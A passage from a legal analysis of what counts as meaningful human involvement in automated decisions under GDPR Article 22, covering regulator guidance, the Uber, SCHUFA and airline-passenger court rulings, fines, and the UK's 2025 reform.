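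The inspector also has no part in the decisions on unflagged returns. Most of these taxpayers will have no complaint, but people may have one when software passes them over for a benefit. If a recruiter reads only the 50 applications that software has picked out of 10,000, the other 9,950 applicants have received an automated rejection. The Working Party treated this kind of sifting as solely automated and did not suggest that the recruiter's work on the shortlist counted as involvement in the rejections.

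A reviewer who sees only flagged people may also assume that the flag is right. The Dutch draft recommends mixing in random cases that the algorithm did not select, so that the reviewer cannot simply trust the selection. The tax administration can also compare the random cases with the flagged ones to see whether its software picks out a particular group too often.

### The record in the impact assessment

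Having a person involved in a decision does not exempt a controller from an impact assessment. Article 35(3)(a) of the GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive evaluations of people, and the Working Party noted that it covers decisions "based" on automated processing, not just those based "solely" on it. The assessment should include the record of human involvement.

The Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) had very few such records. It reported human involvement for more than three quarters of its selection tools and none for almost 15 per cent, and did not know for a small number. But it had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than 10 per cent of the tools. For more than 80 per cent, it either had no assessment done or planned, or did not know. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told it to find out whether the reported involvement was meaningful. In its policy response,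 the Belastingdienst summarised the concern as human involvement that was sometimes missing and sometimes impossible to demonstrate.

A real review probably still counts as human involvement if nobody records it. The Working Party put the duty to record in a separate paragraph, after the requirements that a person must meet to "qualify as human involvement". But Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes controllers responsible for demonstrating that they comply, so an office whose caseworkers study every file and write nothing down may be unable to defend itself. It is worse when nobody follows the careful procedure described in a well-written assessment, which can happen. Decision logs, which the EDPS recommends, are better evidence of what reviewers do.

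### Review on request

On page 27 of the guidelines, the Working Party described the reviewer who steps in under Article 22(3), after a lawful solely automated decision. The requirements resemble those for the earlier reviewer but are stricter. The reviewer "must" have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should make "a thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything the data subject has added. On page 21, the Working Party wrote only that the earlier reviewer should "consider" the data.

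The difference is understandable, because a person who asks for a review has a specific complaint and often new information. Fewer people ask for reviews than receive decisions, so reviewers can spend longer on each case. The Working Party also suggested, as good practice, that the automated decision come with a link to an appeals process, agreed timescales and a named contact.

To use this right well, people have to know why the software decided as it did. The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on such explanations in 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the explanations are meant partly to help people ask for human intervention and challenge the decision.

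The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens uses "meaningful human intervention" for both reviewers, and treats additional information from the data subject as relevant data for both. This brings the first review closer to the standard on page 27. The tax administration preferred "meaningful human contribution" for the first reviewer's part. That term would avoid some confusion, because the Autoriteit had to stress that human intervention after a decision does not make the original profiling lawful.

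### Whether anyone can weigh the data behind a complex model

Some credit and fraud models combine data in ways that even their developers cannot follow. The legal scholar Maja Brkan has objected that no reviewer can weigh all the relevant data behind such a model, a problem Privacy International had also raised in 2017. Some respondents to the Dutch consultation told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in terms people understand.

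One reply is that the reviewer has to decide about a person and need not repeat the model's calculation. A loan officer can look at income, debts and payment history and reach a view without knowing how the model weighted 2,000 variables. This fits the Working Party's final wording, which requires only the relevant data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens proposed a test along these lines, in which the reviewer makes several decisions before the algorithm does and the organisation compares the results. But it also observed that a reviewer with no insight into the algorithm would essentially have to redo the whole assessment, and then the bank saves little by using software.

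Explanation techniques may reduce that work. Some estimate how much each factor contributed to a score, and others show what would have changed the result, such as a higher income. The Dutch authority thought such methods might eventually provide enough insight. The EDPS was more doubtful, because explanations can make people trust a system too much. It cited an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

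The EDPS also noted that many scholars recommend models that people can understand from the start, at least for high-stakes decisions. The Dutch draft on explanations similarly distinguishes a class of "insightful" models, which includes simple rule-based systems and small decision trees, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation*. Choosing such a model solves the problem for the reviewer, but it concedes that the objection holds for complex models.

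These replies work only when a human can judge the case on other grounds. When the model's whole value lies in patterns that no human can assess, as in some kinds of fraud detection, the reviewer can correct factual errors but must otherwise trust the score. The objection is right about these decisions. The Working Party's standard is still workable, but adding a reviewer will not take these decisions outside Article 22, so the controller needs one of the exceptions.

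### Influencing a decision or improving it

The EDPS used "meaningful" in a different sense from the Working Party. In the TechDispatch it defined meaningful oversight as "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system". It separately defined "effective" oversight as involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, though the two definitions are hard to tell apart.

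The EDPS adopted four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues. The operator needs a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", which include trying to make the system's decisions fair. The first three are close to the Working Party's requirements, but the fourth has no counterpart in the guidelines.

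A reviewer can meet the Working Party's test but fail the EDPS's. Suppose software decides 100 loan applications and gets 90 right. A loan officer studies the files and overrides ten decisions, correcting three errors but reversing seven decisions that were right. The bank ends up with 86 correct decisions instead of 90. The officer had authority, considered the data and influenced the results, so under the Working Party's test the decisions are not solely automated. By the EDPS's definition, however, the oversight was not meaningful, because it made the decisions worse.

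A reviewer's bad intentions can undermine a review just as bad judgment can. In an example from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Such a reviewer might understand the claim and the algorithm perfectly and still reject a valid claim that the algorithm would have paid. The authority thought that such interests may hinder meaningful intervention, but the Working Party's requirements do not cover the reviewer's motives.

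Conversely, a person can be actively involved without being able to change any individual decision. An employee might watch a benefits system all day, notice that it misreads certain payslips and report the fault, which the developers repair a week later. If the system refused a claimant before the repair, no human took part in that decision. The employee's involvement is still active and improves the system's decisions, so it seems to satisfy the EDPS's definition of meaningful, though not its separate condition that operators be able to override.

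The EDPS's definition works for its purpose of helping organisations design better oversight, but it would be a poor test of whether Article 22 applies. An organisation can measure the quality of its decisions only over many cases, often long after it made them, whereas a person who has just been refused a loan needs to know now whether the rule applies. People also disagree about what a good decision is. A lender may want fewer defaults, while an applicant may want someone to take an unusual situation into account.

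A quality test would also become harder to pass as software improved. If a system made almost no mistakes, even a careful and independent reviewer could add little, so under this test the oversight would no longer count as meaningful. But people would still have an interest in taking part in decisions about them, which the Commission invoked in 1990, even when the software was accurate.

The Working Party's test has the opposite weakness, since a controller can satisfy it with reviewers who are careless, prejudiced or worse than the machine. Other rules have to deal with such reviewers, including the GDPR's requirement of fair processing and the law against discrimination. But a controller that measures only the quality of its decisions could do well under the EDPS's definition and still break Article 22, if its staff can improve the system but cannot change the decision in the individual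 case they are reviewing.

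## How courts have judged human involvement

Courts usually consider human involvement in disputes over what a company must disclose about a decision. If Article 22 applies, a refused borrower or a dismissed driver can demand an explanation of the logic behind the decision, so the company has a reason to argue that a person made it. The court must then work out what that person did, often from very little evidence.

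Until 2023, courts focused on whoever made the final decision. The CJEU then ruled that a credit score can itself be the decision, which in some cases shifted the focus from the reviewer's conduct to the score's influence.

### The German ruling of 2014

A woman's car finance at first fell through because the credit agency SCHUFA had supplied incorrect information about her, according to a press release from the state data protection commissioner (Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg, 2014). She sued SCHUFA over the information it had given her about her score. According to the law firm Hunton, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit agency must disclose how its algorithm weighs factors and how it composes the reference groups. On 28 January 2014, the court ruled that she could learn which personal data SCHUFA had used, but that the weighting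 and the reference groups were trade secrets.

Human involvement was relevant to the case because German law, following the 1995 directive, entitled people to extra information about solely automated decisions. The court held that scoring leads to such a decision only if the responsible organisation relies solely on the score, without further checking the substance. The rule does not apply if the score is only the basis for a final decision that a human still has to make.

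People who think light involvement is enough rely on the second of these statements. The first is stricter, since it requires someone to check the substance, and it matches the German statute of the time. A 2008 bill, Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes*, defined a decision as solely automated if no person had made a substantive assessment. This definition took effect in 2010, so Germany had a rule against purely formal involvement seven years before the Working Party wrote its guidelines.

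The judgment is weak authority for either side. It predates the guidelines, and the court did not examine what the lender's staff had done with the score or decide whether their review was adequate. SCHUFA avoided the rule because another company made the lending decision.

### Uber and Ola before the Amsterdam District Court

Dutch courts were the first to apply the guidelines' standard in detail. A year earlier, in February 2020, a court in The Hague had ruled on SyRI, a system the Dutch government used to detect benefit and tax fraud. Lazcoz and de Hert note that the court gave no opinion on whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR. It struck down the SyRI legislation for violating the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and took into account that a risk report could significantly affect a person.

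The Amsterdam District Court had to address Article 22 in three cases it decided on 11 March 2021. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola had asked for their data and for information about automated decisions. The court adopted the guidelines' standard of meaningful human involvement by someone with authority and competence.

One case concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its software flagged suspicious activity, that employees of a specialised risk team in Kraków then investigated, and that at least two of them had to agree before it deactivated an account. The court accepted this explanation, which it thought the drivers had not sufficiently disputed, and found that the deactivations were not solely automated. Uber's software also blocked some accounts temporarily without human involvement, but the court thought these blocks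 were too brief to have a legal or similarly significant effect.

Ola did worse on deductions, which its system automatically imposed on drivers for rides it classified as invalid, without any employee taking part. The court held that these deductions fell under Article 22 and that Ola had to explain the main criteria behind them. This part of the case was easy to decide because there was no human review to assess.

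A month later, newspapers and lawyers reported that the court had ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court found that Uber had dismissed them by solely automated decisions. It gave Uber one week to reactivate their accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs. The judgment shows what can follow if a court applies Article 22 to a dismissal, but the court gave it by default because Uber had not appeared, and the judges had tested no evidence about Uber's reviewers.

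### What Uber failed to prove on appeal

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided the three contested cases on 4 April 2023 and reached a different result on the deactivations. Uber again relied on its risk team, but the court concluded that Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was much more than a symbolic act. This reasoning follows the guidelines, which contrast meaningful oversight with a token gesture.

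In its evidence, Uber did not explain what qualifications the employees had or how much they knew. Its messages to the drivers were general and did not show that anybody had considered the individual case. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers received notices that Uber had found they had committed fraud, without any personal contact. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* treats the ruling as a source of specific requirements for genuine human involvement.

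The two courts heard much the same description of the reviewers. They differed mainly in that the District Court expected the drivers to dispute Uber's account with something concrete, while the Court of Appeal expected Uber to support it. The Court of Appeal's approach is fairer, because a driver in London cannot find out what two employees in Kraków read before they agreed. It also gives companies a reason to keep records.

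The requirement that two employees agree could have been a strong safeguard if each independently studied the driver's trips and either could block the deactivation. But if both just saw the same fraud warning and approved the deactivation, the second employee added no protection. Uber's description was consistent with both possibilities.

The court's emphasis on personal contact is more debatable. The guidelines do not require a conversation before the decision, and an employee can sometimes refute an accusation from documents alone, for example when two drivers with similar names have been confused. But in fraud cases the driver's explanation is often part of the relevant data. A detour that looks like an attempt to raise the fare may have been the only way around a closed road. The ruling doesn't require a conversation in every case, and a controller with detailed records of its reasoning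 might succeed without one.

The appeals also covered systems with no human reviewer. Uber's drivers wanted information about the software that matches them with passengers, about upfront pricing and about their average ratings, according to WageIndicator. The appeals court mainly had to consider how strongly these systems affected the drivers, and it took the effects more seriously than the District Court had. The appeals court also ordered Ola to explain its use of earnings profiles and of a "fraud probability score", which estimated how likely a driver was to commit fraud.

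Uber argued that it could withhold some of the information as trade secrets, but the court rejected this, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reported. When Uber did not comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day. Uber therefore had to pay for giving an inadequate account of human review, even though the drivers had sought information and not their jobs.

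### Human review of airline passengers

The CJEU had already set out more exact duties for human reviewers in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided on 21 June 2022. The case concerned a different law, the directive on passenger name records, which are the booking data that airlines collect. A Belgian human rights organisation had challenged the national law that implemented the directive. Under the directive, software compares passengers' data with police databases and with criteria meant to indicate terrorism or serious crime. Staff at a national passenger information unit must review each match individually by non-automated means before passing it to the authorities responsible for acting on it.

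According to figures before the Court, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that the automated processing had wrongly flagged at least five out of every six people it identified. By clearing so many people, the reviewers plainly influenced the results. The figures do not show how many of the remaining passengers the reviewers misjudged, or how many suspects the software missed.

The Court considered the individual review essential because of this error rate. It required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking whether a match concerned someone who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Reviewers also had to check that the automated processing did not discriminate. The units had to document the review so that others could verify its lawfulness, and the authorities had to prefer the result of the human review to the automated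 result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the assessment criteria or their weighting without human involvement. It reasoned that staff might be unable to find out why such a system had produced a match, which would make individual review pointless and could leave passengers without an effective remedy. This is the closest the Court has come to answering Privacy International's 2017 question to the Working Party about models nobody can interpret. But the ruling concerns mass screening of travellers under rules on serious crime, and it would be a large step to conclude from it that a bank may not use an opaque credit model.

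The Court based its judgment on the directive and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, not on Article 22 of the GDPR or the Working Party's guidelines, and it did not use "meaningful" as its test. It still imposed several of the same requirements, and its rules on discrimination and written criteria went further than the guidelines.

Italy's highest administrative court had reached a similar standard without using the Working Party's phrase. In judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State considered an algorithm that had assigned newly hired teachers to schools, sometimes far from home and apparently without regard to their ranking. Drawing on Article 22, it held that the process must include a human contribution capable of checking, validating or refuting the automated decision. An official who can only forward the list would not meet this test. Because the test concerns capability,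 it leaves open whether an official who could refute the result but never looks at it would be enough.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

In the Amsterdam cases, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers, whereas OQ's dispute with SCHUFA involved two companies. SCHUFA had told OQ her score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weighting. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

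The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether producing a score is already an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In its judgment of 7 December 2023 (C-634/21), the CJEU readily found that two of the conditions in Article 22(1) were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a score, and the scoring was plainly automated.

The Court also found that the score had a significant effect, since a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. It concluded that an agency that produces a score makes a decision under Article 22 when the score "plays a determining role in the granting of credit".

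The Court supported this by pointing to the gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic, because it would not have made a decision. The bank would have to explain the logic if its own decision was solely automated, but it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The applicant could end up without an explanation from either. The Court therefore refused to treat the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision.

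An agency that produces such a score therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). A national law that permits the scoring must also comply with the GDPR's general principles. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about the German provision, partly because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholarship, criticised how the Court established that a score was a decision. The other elements were largely undisputed, but for this one the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The criticism has some force, because SCHUFA might send the same score to two banks, one that almost always follows it and one that hardly considers it. The same calculation would then be a decision only in relation to the first bank, and SCHUFA may not know which bank is which.

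However, the Court's reading closes a real gap in protection, because a narrower one would have let companies escape the rule by dividing the work between them. In its reasoning on Article 22, the Court did not use the guidelines, and it used the word "meaningful" only when quoting the right to information about the logic involved.

### From the reviewer's powers to the score's weight

Under the guidelines, a court examines the bank's reviewer, including their authority, competence and use of the data, whereas under the "draws strongly" test it examines how much the score contributed to the result. The two approaches will often lead to the same answer. For example, if a clerk confirms every refusal within seconds, the bank's decision is solely automated and the score has also determined it.

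The two tests can give different results. Suppose an experienced loan officer reads each application and is free to depart from the score, but trusts it so much that a poor score nearly always leads to refusal. The officer's decisions are probably not solely automated, so the bank complies with the guidelines. But because the bank draws strongly on the score, SCHUFA has made an automated decision under the CJEU's wording, without anyone at SCHUFA reviewing it.

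Conversely, a bank's software might refuse loans without any human involvement, using fifty factors of which the SCHUFA score is a minor one. The bank has then made a solely automated decision, but SCHUFA probably has not.

Lawyers disagree about whether a competent reviewer can still take a case outside Article 22. Thomas Fuchs, Hamburg's data protection commissioner, thought one could when he commented on the judgment in December 2023. He warned organisations using AI to prepare decisions that the final decision-makers need expertise and enough time to question its assessment. On this view, a lender with such reviewers does not draw strongly on the score, because the reviewers form their own opinion. The finding that banks refused loans in almost all cases described lenders that used hardly any discretion.

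The contrary view is that the test concerns the score's influence and has no exception for good reviewers. Even if an expert at the bank has excellent reasons to follow the score, the applicant still needs SCHUFA's explanation to challenge the refusal, and the expert cannot provide it. The Court's worry about a gap in protection therefore applies just as much.

For the agency, the second view fits the judgment better. A competent reviewer matters only if the review makes the score less decisive. The judgment changed little for the bank, whose own decision is still not solely automated if a person meaningfully reviews it. Commentators on the case often confuse these two questions because they do not specify whose decision they mean.

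The judgment also left open when a score stops being decisive and how anyone could prove it, according to *Datenschutzrechtliche Grenzen für das Scoring*, a December 2023 analysis by the German think tank cep. A score is decisive if a poor one leads to refusal in almost all cases. The Court did not say what would follow if a poor score led to refusal in 70 per cent of cases, or if it only raised the interest rate.

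### Austria's employment service

In an Austrian case, the court applied the new test to an organisation that both produced the scores and employed the people who used them. The public employment service, the AMS, had developed a system that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work and classified them as high, medium or low. The classification affected what support job seekers could get. Advisers were supposed to discuss it with them and had the final say on it.

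The Austrian data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the prohibition that December. The court accepted that the advisers made the final decision, and the instructions to them supported this.

The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling. It held that the calculation can be an automated decision if its result decisively guides the adviser, even if the adviser formally decides. The lower court had to examine whether the result guided advisers in this way. The instructions could show what advisers were supposed to do with the calculated chances, but not how often they departed from them.

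This extended the test beyond the facts of the SCHUFA case. The CJEU had stressed that three parties were involved there, and its argument about a gap in protection does not fit an organisation that has all the relevant information itself, since a job seeker can ask the AMS how its system works. But the effect on the job seeker is the same whether the score comes from inside or outside the organisation. If other courts follow the Austrian approach, an employer or a bank with its own scoring software could no longer rely only on its reviewers' power to overrule the software. It would also have to consider how often they follow it.

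The Austrian court repeated the test in June 2026, in a dispute about the right to information. In VwGH (2026), the appellant had asked whether this right applies only if there is a specific automated decision, or also if the appellant might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to one. The court referred to its earlier case law, under which profiling counts as a decision if it decisively guides what a third party does and thereby significantly affects the person.

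### Proving that a score was decisive

The "draws strongly" test is difficult in practice for people who sue a credit agency, because they know that a bank refused them but cannot see how it used the score. German courts disagreed in 2025 about who bears the consequences.

In its judgment of 29 April 2025, the Regional Court of Bayreuth helped claimants by presuming that the score had decisively influenced a paying customer of the agency, unless the agency showed otherwise (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). Companies rarely pay for information they ignore, so it is reasonable to presume that they use the score. It is less obvious that they use it decisively, since a lender may treat it as one factor among several.

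Nuremberg's Higher Regional Court was stricter in June 2025, holding in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility that the score had influenced the other company was not enough. The data subject had to prove an unlawful automated decision, and the agency had no secondary duty to supply details. The court also set a high threshold for a significant effect. The contract had to concern an important part of the person's life, and the court considered whether the person could still get the service elsewhere, even on clearly worse terms.

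The Higher Regional Court in Munich ruled similarly on 14 July 2025, rejecting a claim to stop an agency from calculating scores automatically. According to the published headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the claim failed because the claimant had not specifically shown that a company's decision rested solely, or at least decisively, on the score. The court reasoned that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere calculation of a probability.

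The Federal Court of Justice took a middle course on 21 October 2026 in four cases against SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given the claimants tables of their scores, the types of data behind them and the associated risks of default (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). The claimants wanted to know how the scoring method worked. The Higher Regional Court of Dresden had largely agreed with them, but the Federal Court set aside its judgments and sent the cases back (n-tv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

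The court made proof easier for consumers, who need to show only that a company received their score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive (Hesse 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). If the Dresden court finds that the conditions are met, the information SCHUFA supplied in 2023 was insufficient, but the Dresden court must still determine what else SCHUFA has to disclose.

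The lawyer Beata Hubrig calls this the "lightning and thunder rule" in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026). If a refusal follows the score, the court infers that the score caused it. Hubrig describes this as a reversal of the burden of proof. In German law a factual presumption is usually somewhat weaker, because the opponent can defeat it by showing a serious possibility that events took another course. SCHUFA would probably need evidence from the bank to do this, such as a record that an employee refused the loan because the applicant had no regular income.

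Hubrig also objects that people get the fuller explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage. Someone about to look for a flat cannot use this right to check how SCHUFA calculates the score a landlord will see. This is a good policy objection, but the GDPR attaches the right to an explanation mainly to automated decisions, and a score nobody has yet relied on is hard to describe as one. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, after the ruling.

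### Fines for decisions without a reviewer

Data protection authorities have mostly fined companies that had no human reviewer or lacked the safeguards required for lawful automated decisions. Italy's authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million in June 2021. Lazcoz and de Hert record that the company's violations included failing to provide the Article 22(3) safeguards for its automated decisions about riders. In 2023, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for refusing to explain why its software had denied a credit card to a customer with a good income. In 2025, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for similar failings.

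The Dutch fine against Uber in 2026 was far larger, but the authority again treated the decisions as fully automated. It took a stricter view of automatic suspensions than the Amsterdam District Court took of temporary blocks in 2021. The courts may decide in Uber's appeal whether they now agree with the stricter view.

None of these fines depended on a finding that a reviewer was present but contributed nothing of substance. That is harder for an authority to prove than the absence of a reviewer, for which the company's own description of its process may be enough. The authority has to show that the reviewer's contribution was not substantive, or persuade a court that the company must prove that it was.

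Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, explain why it is difficult to prove directly that a reviewer relied too much on a machine. Proof requires knowing what the right decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. They are discussing the AI Act's duty to help human overseers remain aware of automation bias, but the point applies equally to a loan officer. An officer who agreed with a score that later proved wrong might have made the same mistake without it.

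### Who must prove involvement, and what is undecided

The Amsterdam appeal ruling avoids this difficulty by requiring the controller to show who the reviewers were, what they knew and how they dealt with the individual case, rather than what went on in their minds. This is consistent with the controller's duty to demonstrate compliance under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, which the CJEU restated in SCHUFA. The CJEU was not discussing proof of human involvement, so the Amsterdam approach is persuasive but does not bind courts in other countries.

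The position is different when the claimant sues a credit agency. In Germany, the presumption helps only if the claimant first shows that the agency sent a score and that a refusal followed, so a person whom no company has yet refused cannot rely on it.

Courts have enforced some of the guidelines' conditions more than others. Uber lost because it could not show that its reviewers were competent or had considered the individual case. The passenger data ruling requires written criteria and records, and the Italian ruling requires the power to refute a result. No court in these cases set a minimum time for a review or specified how often a reviewer must disagree.

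The CJEU has not had to decide what a reviewer must do to keep a decision outside Article 22. Its next major judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court explained what information she could demand and how to protect trade secrets, but the case involved no dispute about a human reviewer. The Court has yet to decide how the guidelines' conditions relate to the "draws strongly" test, and whether that test covers scores that an organisation produces for its own staff.

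## Meaningful human involvement in legislation

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A nominal reviewer therefore does not exempt a decision from the UK rules on solely automated decisions, whereas the CJEU has not yet had to decide this question under the GDPR. But the Act that introduced the UK definition also made most solely automated decisions lawful. EU legislators have written other duties for people who work alongside software, without using the word "meaningful", and California has listed the tasks a human must perform.

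### Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept the GDPR in domestic law as the UK GDPR. Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 brought into force.

Article 22A defines a significant decision, as before, as one with a legal or similarly significant effect. It also keeps the word "solely", but a decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, which is close to what Lazcoz and de Hert had proposed for the EU text. A British bank can therefore no longer argue that having a clerk confirm every score within seconds keeps its decisions from being solely automated.

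Under Article 22A(2), anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The EU text has no such duty. *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025), written by four Latham & Watkins lawyers for Privacy Laws & Business, said that it was unclear what this meant in practice and that the Bill's explanatory notes did not help. A decision that rests mainly on a profile can still have meaningful human involvement, but a loan officer who nearly always follows the score has more to explain than one who treats it as one factor among several. Like the CJEU's "draws strongly" test, the duty concerns how heavily a decision relies on a score, but it is relevant only to whether human involvement is meaningful, not to whether a credit agency's score is itself a decision.

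Article 22B still prohibits two kinds of significant, solely automated decisions. A controller may not take one using sensitive data unless the person has explicitly consented, or unless there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. A controller also may not take one that relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is a purpose such as crime prevention or safeguarding for which the Act does not require the usual weighing of the controller's interests against the person's.

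Other solely automated decisions are lawful if the controller complies with the rest of the UK GDPR and the safeguards in Article 22C. It must inform people about the decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result. Parliament did not require this later intervention to be "meaningful". A court would probably still reject an empty review, because people cannot really contest a decision if the reviewer has no power to change it, but the wording leaves that to interpretation.

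### Why the Act adopts the standard and loosens the rule

Before February 2026, if the clerk's check was only a token one, the bank needed a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify refusing the loan. Under the new articles the refusal still counts as solely automated, but the bank may make it if it uses no sensitive data and provides the safeguards. It can usually rely on its legitimate interests. According to the Latham & Watkins lawyers, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), considered this the most significant effect of the change.

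The definition and the relaxation serve the same policy. In its summary, also titled *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the government describes a "more permissive framework" in which organisations may automate more decisions but must implement safeguards. The safeguards then become the main protection, so it matters a great deal which decisions they cover. If a bank could avoid them by involving a clerk in name only, the applicant would not get a human decision and would have no right to demand one.

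The change also gives controllers less reason to involve a human. A bank that employed the clerk only to avoid the prohibition has less reason to pretend that a person makes the decision, and an applicant who learns that software refused the loan is better off than one who believes a person did. But the bank also has less reason to employ a reviewer who studies the files. Under the old Article 22, a controller that had no exception to rely on had to involve someone properly or stop automating the decision. Now it can offer a review afterwards, which helps only the people who ask for one.

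Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* criticised this part of the reform. The legal charity welcomed the definition but called it a separate issue, since the restriction would no longer apply to a rubber-stamped decision made without sensitive data. It also thought that ministers had obscured the change. Baroness Jones, the minister responsible for the Bill in the House of Lords, had described the clause as an attempt to ensure meaningful human involvement, which describes the definition well enough but not the removal of the prohibition from most decisions.

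The government expected the remaining prohibition on using sensitive data to reduce the risk of discrimination. Public Law Project replied that other data can stand in for sensitive characteristics, as a postcode can for ethnic origin. It also pointed to the algorithm that lowered the A-level results of disadvantaged students in England in 2020 without using sensitive data. Poverty is not a special category under the GDPR, so a rule based on those categories would not have helped the students on that ground. This is a convincing objection to limiting the prohibition to sensitive data, but it doesn't show that a human reviewer would have treated the students better. The Information Commissioner welcomed the reform and thought it struck a good balance between the benefits of automation and extra protection for sensitive data.

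### The power to say what counts

Article 22D(1) lets the Secretary of State decide by regulation that certain kinds of cases do, or do not, have meaningful human involvement. A minister could declare that checking a sample of decisions never counts, or that a brief check of a certain kind always does. According to the Bill's explanatory notes, which the Latham & Watkins lawyers quote, the government wanted to be able to respond to "constantly emerging technologies". Ministers can also use Article 22D to specify which effects are similarly significant and to add to the required safeguards.

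A minister can redefine a central concept through regulations, which both Houses must approve but cannot amend. Public Law Project therefore overstated its objection that a minister could do this without parliamentary scrutiny.

The stronger complaint is that the Act sets no minimum standard for human involvement. When the Labour Party was in opposition, Baroness Jones proposed an amendment to an earlier bill under which a review would count only if the reviewer had the necessary competence, training, authority to alter the decision, and analytical understanding of the data. Public Law Project asked that the new Bill set the same minimum and prevent regulations from changing it. Parliament passed the Act without it. The Act uses the Working Party's word "meaningful" but includes none of its requirements for the reviewer.

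### Different standards for police and intelligence services

Section 80 also rewrote the rules for law enforcement in the Data Protection Act 2018. These rules use the same definition of a solely automated decision but cover only decisions with adverse effects. The police may withhold the safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid obstructing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. Here Parliament did apply the word "meaningful" to a later review, perhaps because the person affected may not know about the decision and so cannot ask for a review.

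The standard for the intelligence services is lower. A decision counts as entirely automated only if nobody has an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. Under a literal reading, a decision would not be entirely automated if an analyst could have stopped it but never looked at it. The ICO understood the government to mean that an unused opportunity would not be enough, and asked the government to say so clearly in the Bill or the explanatory notes. The Act as passed still refers only to an opportunity.

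### The Information Commissioner's draft guidance

On 31 March 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), which includes *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says a reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. The reviewer should also have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limits and risks, and should take the relevant data into account.

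These criteria largely repeat the Working Party's, but the demand to understand the system's logic is closer to what Privacy International wanted in 2017. The ICO writes that controllers "must" make human involvement active and not a token gesture, but only that the reviewer "should" meet the criteria. As Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, the regulator uses these words to separate legal requirements from good practice.

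The draft sets firmer requirements for timing and coverage. A human must become involved before the controller applies the decision, while it can still be changed. The reviewer should apply the criteria to every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as meaningful involvement.

In one ICO example, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement. That is generous to employers, because the ICO doesn't mention whether the manager asked the employee for a reason, which the clocking-in data would not show.

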